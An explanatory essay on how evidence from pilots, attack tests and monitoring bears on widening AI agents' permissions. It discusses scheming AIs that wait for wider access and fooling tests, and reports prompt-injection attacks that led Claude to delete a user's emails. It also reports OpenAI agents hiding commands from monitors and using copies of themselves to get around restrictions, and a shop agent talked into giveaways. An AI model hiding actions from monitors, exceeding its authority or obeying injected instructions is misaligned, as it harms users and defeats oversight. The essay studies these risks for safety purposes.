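*A Closer Look at Before and After*, the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can safely test an AI only before it is able to kill everyone, but its good behaviour has to continue once it is able to. The supplement compares this with making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. Someone could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abused his power. But the townspeople would be watching and could still remove him, so the test would show little about what he would do with an army.

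Developers could test an AI by trying to make it believe that it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI dim enough to be fooled, and that being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. Researchers with a good enough theory of how the AI thinks might reproduce in the laboratory the state it would be in when it had the real option, but the theory would remain untested in the conditions that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions in many settings but fails near the speed of light. The only early signs of this were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

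Most permissions for today's agents are far from this extreme. If an agent misuses a payment card, its developer can usually find out, compensate the user and take the card away. Here the before-and-after argument gives reason to distrust tests done under restriction, but it does not mean that the developer has only one try. The argument applies fully where misuse would prevent anyone from correcting the agent afterwards.

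Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, accepts much of this argument. He calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs", and those in which it is safe to test the AI "safe inputs". Developers need good behaviour on safe inputs to carry over to dangerous ones, and they cannot learn from a catastrophic failure. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways this could fail. The AI may be scheming, meaning it deliberately misleads its developers as part of a plan to gain power. Or it may have been sincere, but the new options change how it behaves. For example, power might corrupt it, or its good behaviour might prove brittle when it has an unfamiliar option.

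Carlsmith regards scheming as the hardest part of the problem, because a competent schemer tries to behave exactly as a safe AI would. He thinks researchers might make fake opportunities more convincing by directly altering an AI's internal picture of the world. But he does not think developers can count on them, because some situations, such as a world after great technological progress, may be much harder to fake than to recognise as fake. If developers train an AI until a detection method no longer finds scheming, they may only have taught the AI to hide it better. Carlsmith thinks this is less likely if they use the method only to check the result of training.

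### The economics of starting small

The economist Joel Sobel modelled a similar problem between people in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). Someone has to decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Reliable behaviour builds that person's reputation, and Sobel described when that person benefits from exploiting it. In one of his models, a lender makes gradually larger loans to a borrower who may be a friend or an enemy.

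Joel Watson developed the idea in *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). In these models, two partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. Low initial stakes give an untrustworthy partner a chance to cheat while cheating does little damage. Watson found that two trustworthy partners can establish cooperation this way no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first. A research summary on the grants database Grantome gives the example of arms treaties, in which countries usually disarm in phases because a large agreement made quickly would be disastrous for the side that kept to it if the other cheated.

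Starting small exposes an untrustworthy party only if that party prefers a small gain now to the chance of a large one later. Suppose an agent can gain 1 by misusing its access now, after which its developer will shut it down. If it behaves well instead, it has a 50% chance of reaching a stage where misuse would gain it 100. Let d be the value to the agent, today, of one unit of gain at the later stage. Waiting pays if

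d × 0.5 × 100 > 1

which is true whenever d is above 0.02. The agent will misbehave now only if it values later gains at less than 2% of present ones. A small trial with these stakes would expose extremely impatient agents, including those that care about nothing beyond the current task, and would pass all the others.

Smaller steps expose more agents. If misuse at the next stage would gain only 3, the agent waits only if d is above 0.67. If it would gain 2, an agent that discounts the future at all gains more by misbehaving now. Looking further ahead does not change this if the gain doubles at each stage and the agent has a 50% chance of reaching each one. After seven stages misuse would gain 128, but the agent would have less than a 1% chance of getting there. But a developer who promotes every agent with a clean record raises the chance of reaching each stage from 50% to nearly 100%, which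 makes waiting attractive again.

Hua and Watson (2022) analyse this trade-off in *Starting small in project choice*, using a model with many types of agent. In each period, a principal, such as a manager, chooses a level of trust α between 0 and 1. If the agent cooperates, both receive α for that period and the relationship continues. If the agent betrays, it receives αx, the principal loses αc, and the relationship ends. Only the agent knows x, which measures how tempting betrayal is. If the agent values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, endless cooperation at full trust is worth 1/(1 − δ) to it. An agent whose x is higher than this will eventually betray the principal.

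If δ is 0.9, endless cooperation is worth 10. An agent with x = 12 gets 12α by betraying now, at trust level α. If trust is about to rise to α′, the agent gets α + 0.9 × 12α′ by cooperating once and then betraying, so waiting is better when the rise is more than about 1.9%. For an agent with x = 20, the threshold is 5.6%. The agents with the most to gain from betrayal therefore tend to reveal themselves first, and trust has to rise very slowly to expose the others. In Hua and Watson's solution, trust starts low and rises gradually to its maximum, and cooperation can begin whatever the mix of agents.

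An AI agent's permissions often widen in jumps; for example, it is either allowed to send email or not. Spending limits are one of the few permissions a developer could raise by a few percent at a time.

Starting small can also be useful when deceit is not a concern. In a 2003 model by Rauch and Watson, which Hua and Watson summarise, two partners have the same information and neither knows how well they will work together. Sometimes they do best to begin with a small project to find out. Many pilots of AI agents have this purpose, and the statistics of failure suit it well because nobody is hiding anything.

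Laboratory experiments support starting small with people. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019) let subjects choose the stakes in a two-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The subjects started small to achieve cooperation. In *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction*, principals earned more when the stakes started small than when they were equal throughout. But people in an experiment know that another round is coming and want the money from it, and an AI agent may have no comparable interest in its future.

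### Reasons to expect the same behaviour at every stage

To wait strategically, an agent has to know that it is restricted and that the restrictions may loosen. It also needs a goal that extends beyond its current task, and it has to expect that goal to survive further training. Without such a goal, d in the example above is zero, and the agent takes the gain of 1 at its first opportunity. Carlsmith suggests that researchers study these conditions one at a time, in systems that don't meet all of them.

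Researchers could test whether an agent is behaving well only while it waits for wider access. They would offer it chances to take small forbidden gains and vary whether it expects good conduct to bring wider access later. If it takes the gains equally often in both cases, it is probably not looking ahead. If it refuses them mainly when it expects wider access, that is evidence of waiting. An agent that refuses every time could be either careful or waiting for something else. Even strong evidence that an agent is not waiting would not rule out the case in Bostrom's sponsor example, where the AI had no plan until it found a better option.

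Many failures also have nothing to do with a long-term plan. A careless agent misreads an instruction, or an overeager one exceeds its authority to finish the job, perhaps by deleting files that are in its way. Neither has a reason to wait for wider permissions, because anything it gains comes from the current task. The motives OpenAI has observed in its agents' misbehaviour concerned the task. Carlsmith notes that flawed training might produce an AI that cheats or seeks unauthorised resources but would never try to take over. If most failures are of this kind, a trial with plenty of real opportunities to misbehave is good evidence of how the agent will behave later.

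This view predicts that misuse after a promotion will mostly resemble earlier near misses and occur at similar rates per opportunity. It would be hard to defend if some kind of misuse never occurred in hundreds of early opportunities and then became common soon after review ended. Many careless failures do not rule out that an agent is also waiting for looser restrictions, since the same agent could make honest mistakes and still hold back its most valuable misuse.

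Training may also give an agent something like a stable character. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. People trust their friends this way because they expect them to be decent in new situations too. Similarly, an agent that has learned to follow instructions in general might respect the limits on a $2,000 purchase for the same reason it respects them on a $50 one.

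Carlsmith illustrates how developers could check this. Suppose an AI could do many tasks better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power, and its developers train it not to press it. They want to know whether it will still refrain when it first talks to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of several other teams out of the training and test the AI with those fans first. If it never presses the button with any of these groups, and is not trying to mislead anyone, there is little reason to expect it to press it for the first time with Dolphins fans.

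The example works because one group of fans is much like another. Carlsmith concedes that the move from safe to dangerous situations may differ from every change that developers can study safely. Trust in a friend also draws on long experience with people in general, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In it, Carlsmith replies that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

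Testers can raise the possible gain from misuse and reduce the apparent supervision, including with kinds of temptation they left out of training. If misuse stayed equally rare, that would strengthen the case for a stable character, while an increase under either change would weaken it. *Generalization and caution agenda* similarly treats the move from supervised to unsupervised work as a change in conditions whose effects researchers can measure. Such measurements are reliable only to the extent that the agent believes the situation is real, so experiments on whether models recognise tests are directly relevant. Experiments on how bad behaviour spreads from one setting to another are also relevant.

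A last reason for optimism is that developers can divide a large leap into many smaller ones. Carlsmith argues that each generation of AI has to behave well only with the options it actually meets, and can then help people make the next generation safe. No single AI has to stay safe all the way from roughly human ability to vastly greater intelligence. He also advises developers not to make an AI more capable at the same time as they give it dangerous options. In his analogy, it is easier to predict whether a very kind person would rob someone if given the chance than what that person would do after taking a drug that raised their intelligence. This is another reason not to change an agent's model and its permissions at the same time.

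Widening permissions in small steps still leaves a first occasion when misbehaviour could succeed and be impossible to undo. Carlsmith says that each leap to new dangerous situations is a separate try, although success in one is evidence about the next. The discussion in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a case for expecting some warning, because an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expects more powerful AIs to come later and sees this as its best chance. But the discussion still treats a 95% chance of success as a significantly new situation. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because the thesis depends on what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

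If gradually widening permissions works as its defenders hope, the middle stages should produce some failures small enough to correct, and the corrections should still hold at the next stage. It would be strong evidence against gradual widening if an agent behaved well through many stages with real opportunities for misuse, then seriously misused its permissions as soon as it was likely to succeed. A record with no failures at any stage would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a trustworthy agent or from one waiting for a better opportunity.

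## What pilots and usage data have recorded

Claude in Chrome has one of the fullest public records of any agent whose permissions have widened. Anthropic published the limits of the first pilot and the results of attack tests at each main stage, so outsiders can see what evidence the company relied on when it loosened those limits.

### The Claude in Chrome pilot

The pilot began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's premium Max plan. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, the company wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting in their browsers and whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Claude could not use websites in some high-risk categories, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. Users decided which other sites it could use, and by default it asked them before it published anything, made a purchase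 or shared personal data. Anthropic also advised users to start with sites they trusted and avoid those that involved financial, legal or medical information.

These limits protected the testers by reducing the opportunities for harm. A thief would probably want access to a bank account, but Claude couldn't open a bank's website. Testers who kept to trusted sites would have exposed Claude to few hidden instructions. The pilot could therefore have gone months without a serious incident even if Claude was easy to deceive.

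Anthropic ran 123 test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios, in an experimental "autonomous mode" that lets Claude act with few approvals, so the tests gave Claude wider permissions than most testers would. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one of them, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted as "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

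The safeguards stopped that attack and cut the overall success rate to 11.2%. Anthropic also tried four types of attack specific to browsers. Some hid instructions in invisible form fields or in a tab's title. The safeguards cut the success rate of these four types from 35.7% to 0%.

If each attack had an 11.2% chance of succeeding, Claude would have about a 30% chance of withstanding ten in a row. So if the testers had met only ten such attacks in total, the pilot could easily have ended with a clean record.

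Willison called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate, and said he had trouble imagining that releasing such a tool without completely reliable protection could be a good idea. He also objected to relying on confirmations, because he thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks. He still considered Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen.

### Why Anthropic widened the permissions

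Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to its other paid plans on 18 December. In the December announcement, it said it was ready to expand "after months of real-world testing", which sounds like an argument from a clean record. It had given a more specific reason in November.

That reason was a new round of attack tests, which Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes. The attacker was a program that combined techniques already known to work, adapted them as it went, and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacker's success rate was about 1% against a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, with new safeguards. Anthropic said this was still a meaningful risk.

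By the general release in August 2026, Claude in Chrome had three layers of defence:

- Anthropic trains the model on a growing library of attacks. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, the company adds it to the library.
- Probes scan what Claude is about to read, such as a web page or an email. If a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user.
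- A classifier checks each action before Claude takes it, by the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Users can switch off the automatic approval that this classifier provides.

Anthropic had by then replaced its original test because no attack in it succeeded against the newest models, even without the probes and classifier. The new test used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses.

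| Reported | Version of Claude | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version, without new safeguards | 123 cases | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | Pilot version, with new safeguards | 123 cases | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 with new safeguards | Adaptive attacker | about 1% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 without added safeguards | Stronger attacks | 17.6% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | Stronger attacks | 16.7% |
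| August 2026 | Opus 5 without added safeguards | Stronger attacks | 3.8% |
| August 2026 | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 with probes and classifier | Stronger attacks | 0% |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 with probes and classifier | Stronger attacks | 0.3% |

The results for Opus 4.5 show how much a low failure rate depends on the attacks used in the test. In November 2025, the model with the new safeguards failed about 1% of the time. On the newer test, with the best safeguards from that month, it failed 16.7% of the time. The tests differed in other ways too, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But people who used the extension that winter probably had much less protection against a skilled attacker than the 1% suggested. The current figures of 0% and 0.3% could also prove too optimistic once attackers improve, and Anthropic describes prompt injection as a moving target.

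Anthropic based its case for the general release on these defences and tests, and did not cite how many sessions had passed without an incident. Evidence from real use came in through the library, which draws on monitoring as well as on outside red-teamers and Anthropic's own automated attackers.

This was a better argument than a count of clean sessions would have been. By the rule of three, users would have to face about 1,000 real attacks with no successes to show that fewer than 0.3% succeed. If one session in 10,000 contained an attack, that would take 10 million sessions, and someone would still have to check whether any attacks had worked. Testers can run 1,000 attacks directly on an agent that already has the wider permissions.

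The pilot was still useful for finding kinds of attack that testers hadn't thought of. Anthropic gave this as a reason for running it, because internal tests can't reproduce everything people ask for or every site they visit. However, monitoring adds an attack to the library only if someone detects it, and the attacks most worth learning from may be those that succeed unnoticed.

Willison's demand for completely reliable protection remains unmet. If a million users each faced one attack, a success rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 successful attacks, and a rate of 11.2% would mean 112,000. Anthropic checked the successful attacks in its latest tests by hand and reported that all involved low-severity scenarios, so most of the 3,000 might do little damage. Automatic approval partly answers Willison's objection about users, because they no longer have to judge every risky action, but it makes their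 safety depend more on the classifier.

Attack tests also leave out ordinary mistakes. If a user asks for running shoes and Claude buys a bad pair from a legitimate shop, the purchase matches the request and involves no attack. Logs of refused purchases would cover such errors better.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Claude Code has a much larger record, and its users choose how closely to supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) combines data from Claude Code with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for the other agents it could see only individual calls and could not reconstruct how they fitted together.

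The median Claude Code turn, measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

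By default, Claude Code needs its user's approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the increase in interruptions is modest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users give Claude more freedom without intervening much more often. Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the data can't show how many of those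 turns they were watching.

Interruptions don't measure misbehaviour. The most common reason for one, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. An assessor who wanted to use interruptions as a record of near misses would have to pick out the few that prevented harm.

The rise in automatic approval shows that people trust Claude Code more as they use it, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem that their trust is justified. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Someone who lost important files in their fortieth session and gave up would not be among them. Trust could appear to grow with experience partly because dissatisfied users leave. Anthropic also notes that some people may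 be changing the default setting to suit a preference they already had.

Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. In 35% of these cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% to request approval before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. If it asks about harmless choices and goes ahead with dangerous ones, frequent questions would provide little protection.

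### What few irreversible actions mean for the record

In the sample of tool calls from other companies' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

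Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's manual check found that it had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The real level of supervision is therefore probably lower than the figures suggest. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

The low share of irreversible actions means that these agents rarely had a chance to do permanent damage. It also means that the record contains little evidence about how they would behave if they had more chances. Of nearly a million tool calls, only about 8,000 were irreversible. Even if an investigator had followed up all 8,000 and found no serious harm, the rule of three would give a bound of about 0.04% per irreversible action, more than a hundred times weaker than the bound for a million trials. (Anthropic's study did not follow up the consequences, so it supports no such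 bound.)

The 8,000 actions also vary widely. If 1 in 100 were a payment, the sample would contain 80 payments, and many of those might come from the same few companies. Some of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic cannot tell whether the financial trades Claude orders take place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

The human filter pitfall probably applies as well. If companies reserve the riskiest irreversible actions for their staff, the 8,000 are a poor sample of the irreversible actions an agent would take with wider permissions.

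Even if only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, they could affect a large share of tasks. An agent may make dozens of file edits that are easy to undo, then send the result to a customer. If the average task took 50 tool calls and no task included more than one irreversible action, 40% of tasks would include one. Anthropic points out that its sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls, so the 0.8% reflects the volume of activity and is a poor guide to how often a user's task has a permanent effect.

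Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. Even a good record in coding under close human review would carry over poorly to those fields, since reviewers there would probably miss more of the agent's mistakes.

### Whether models can handle more autonomy than they get

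Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It gives three pieces of evidence. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that existing models had unused ability. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

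The comparison with METR's estimate is the weakest of these. METR's five-hour figure is the time a person would need for a task, and a model may finish the same task much faster. The estimate also covers tasks the model completes only half the time, in a test where failure has no real consequences. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measurements are not directly comparable.

The steady growth in turn length is better evidence, because new models alone should have made the length jump when they came out. Changes in the product or in the mix of users could still have caused the growth. It also shows only that people gave Claude longer tasks, not how those tasks turned out.

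The data from Anthropic's staff do include outcomes, but Claude judged whether the sessions had succeeded, and the models changed during those months. People also intervened an average of 3.3 times per session, so the successes were partly theirs. Engineers who are used to Claude may have learned to give it clearer instructions, which would reduce how often they intervene but not how often a new user would need to.

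These findings make it likely that Claude is capable enough for many users to let it work longer and still get good results. Whether they should also let it delete data or spend money depends on how often it would misuse those permissions, and none of the three measurements counts harmful actions. An experiment could test this more directly by randomly assigning similar tasks to close or light supervision and comparing both damage and success rates. If light supervision caused no more damage than close supervision across many tasks where damage was possible, the case for wider permissions would be much stronger.

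Usage has continued to grow. A later study by Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. The study covers about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. With fewer than two sessions per person on average, the sample gives a broad view of what people do with the agent but not a long history of any one user's experience.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

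OpenAI has looked for misbehaviour more directly, by monitoring the coding agents its own staff use. In March 2026 it reported that it had monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months (a trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on a task). About 1,000 of them led to alerts of moderate severity, and none led to an alert at the highest level.

The monitor was an AI model, by then GPT-5.4 Thinking. It read everything the agent saw and did, as well as the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. The system covered more than 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic.

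Some agents encoded commands in a way that could hide them from a monitor, or called other copies of themselves to get around a restriction. Others tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI's explanation was that its agents could work around restrictions too readily when trying to finish a user's task. It found no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation, and no case of sabotage or scheming.

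This record is more useful than a count of completed tasks because it includes near misses and the agents' reasoning, which gives some evidence of why they acted. If they were only trying to complete the task, there is less reason to worry that they are behaving well just until they get wider permissions.

The alert rate should be calculated over only the trajectories in which an agent met a restriction, since only then could it work around one. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert in about 1 trajectory in 20,000. If agents met a restriction in 1 trajectory in 1,000, they had 20,000 opportunities to work around one and did so in about 5% of them. A developer who wants to give these agents harder tasks, on which they would meet restrictions more often, should plan with the second rate. To calculate it, OpenAI would have to count the trajectories in which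 an agent met a restriction and respected it.

The absence of alerts at the highest level also depends on what the monitor can detect. OpenAI found that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported independently, and other cases too. But employees report what they notice, so this is an easy test that shows little about an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing. OpenAI also runs several monitors over each trajectory, including older models, which reduces the risk that a model will fail to flag a copy of itself. Even so, five months without an alert at the highest level did not rule out serious failures by OpenAI's agents in a different setting, a security evaluation, in July 2026.

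### Agents that trade and run shops

The public evidence on agents and money comes mostly from small experiments. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It could not pay for anything itself, so a person completed each purchase.

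Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, and it gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Its largest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount although 99% of its customers were staff, it announced that it would end the discount, then resumed it within days. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

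The shop produced a more informative record than a cautious pilot would have, because Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. Claudius had many opportunities to fail, and each failure did little harm. People completed the purchases, which limited what Claudius could do with the money but did not correct its judgement about prices, so it still lost money on metal cubes.

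In the second phase, Claudius had newer models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks in which it lost money became rare. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to these procedures. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds.

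Anthropic mentions that the results also improved because employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. An agent that gives in to 1 attempt in 10 would give away 20 items in a month with 200 attempts, but only 2 in a month with 20. Judging by the shop's accounts, the agent would seem ten times harder to manipulate, even though it had not changed. The new tools and procedures probably did help Claudius, but its profits alone are not enough to tell how much.

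Claudius continued to make mistakes on new kinds of problems. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents agreed until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone. A person stepped in before either mistake caused harm, so the shop's accounts would not have included these errors.

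Anthropic then gave reporters at the Wall Street Journal control of Claudius, partly because its own staff were no longer testing it as hard. The reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They tried the set-ups from both phases, so the result does not test the improved shop alone. It suggests that the months of better trading depended heavily on who the customers were. Anthropic had not trained a special model for the shop or added new defences against manipulation, so a product with such defences might do better.

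Another experiment let agents make deals without human approval. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated with one another for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent bought him a snowboard he already owned, a mistake that an approval prompt would probably have caught.

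This is a good record for agents that spend small sums among colleagues. The budget limited how much each person could lose, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive or adversarial. The company also said it did not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Project Deal also showed that users may not notice when an agent serves them badly. Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison, and in two of them it secretly gave some participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When an item sold in both of these versions, once through each model, the stronger model got $3.64 more on average. In one case it sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is neutral. A developer who relied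 on complaints to find bad deals would have missed these losses and thought the agent's record was better than it was.

Andon Labs has since given an agent far wider permissions. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company's founders leased a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent built on Claude, $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. They wanted to find out what Luna could not do, while monitoring every interaction, and did not claim that the vending machines had shown it to be ready. The shop was losing money quickly by September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). That is a useful result for an experiment intended to find an agent's limits, and the loss falls mainly on the people who chose to run it.

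## Human approval compared with automatic approval

When people approve an agent's actions one at a time, the record depends on those people as well as on the agent. A year without harm could mean that the agent proposed nothing harmful, or that its users refused every harmful action it proposed. To tell these apart, an assessor needs to know how many harmful proposals the users would have caught. Anthropic measured this for Claude Code when deciding whether to let a classifier do most of the approving, in a setting it calls auto mode.

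### How auto mode works

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains that auto mode treats actions differently according to how much damage they could do. Claude can read and search files without any check. It can also edit files inside the user's project without one, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. The classifier examines almost everything else, including web requests, changes outside the project and shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing files to erasing a disk.

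The classifier is a language model and works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the material it has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that Claude could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and left out the material because a file or web page might contain hidden instructions. A separate probe checks that material, as in Claude in Chrome.

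The classifier must decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. A user who asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program) may mean only the copies on their own computer, so the classifier should stop Claude from deleting the shared ones. When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. If there is no user to ask, the session ends.

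In the March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's own staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its authority. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

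### Approval fatigue

Few people seem to review permission prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts closely when there are too many, was one of Anthropic's main reasons for making auto mode the default on most paid plans from 14 August 2026.

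These percentages are weaker evidence of fatigue than they look. If 97% of the commands were acceptable, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. Testing how closely people read the prompts requires showing them a command they should refuse.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approvals switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. An assessor who treats Claude Code's history before August as human-approved work would therefore include many actions that nobody approved individually.

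### The study with 1,053 testers

To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

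The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers also got worse as the prompts mounted, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's figures are enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
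| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using the testers and the classifier together would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. For these commands and these people, keeping the prompts as a second check would have added almost nothing.

Both reviewers faced the same dangerous actions, so differences in the agent's behaviour or the difficulty of the work cannot explain the gap between them. An ordinary clean record can't support this comparison, because it contains only one reviewer's decisions and often no dangerous proposals.

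The exact size of the gap is less certain. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that came out ahead. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so a developer working on her own company's database might read more carefully than they did. But real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier, and at three times the testers' rate they would catch only about 41%.

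Anthropic does not report how often either reviewer stopped harmless commands in the study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March makes it unlikely that the classifier came close to blocking everything, though Anthropic measured that figure on different actions and has changed the classifier since. Anthropic also does not say how many different dangerous commands the study used. If there were only 20, each shown to about 50 testers, the classifier's 89% would be based on 20 independent cases.

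A larger limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous. In real work, whether a command is harmful often depends on what the user meant, which the user knows better than any classifier. The testers lacked this advantage because the project was not theirs and the planted command was unrelated to anything they wanted.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

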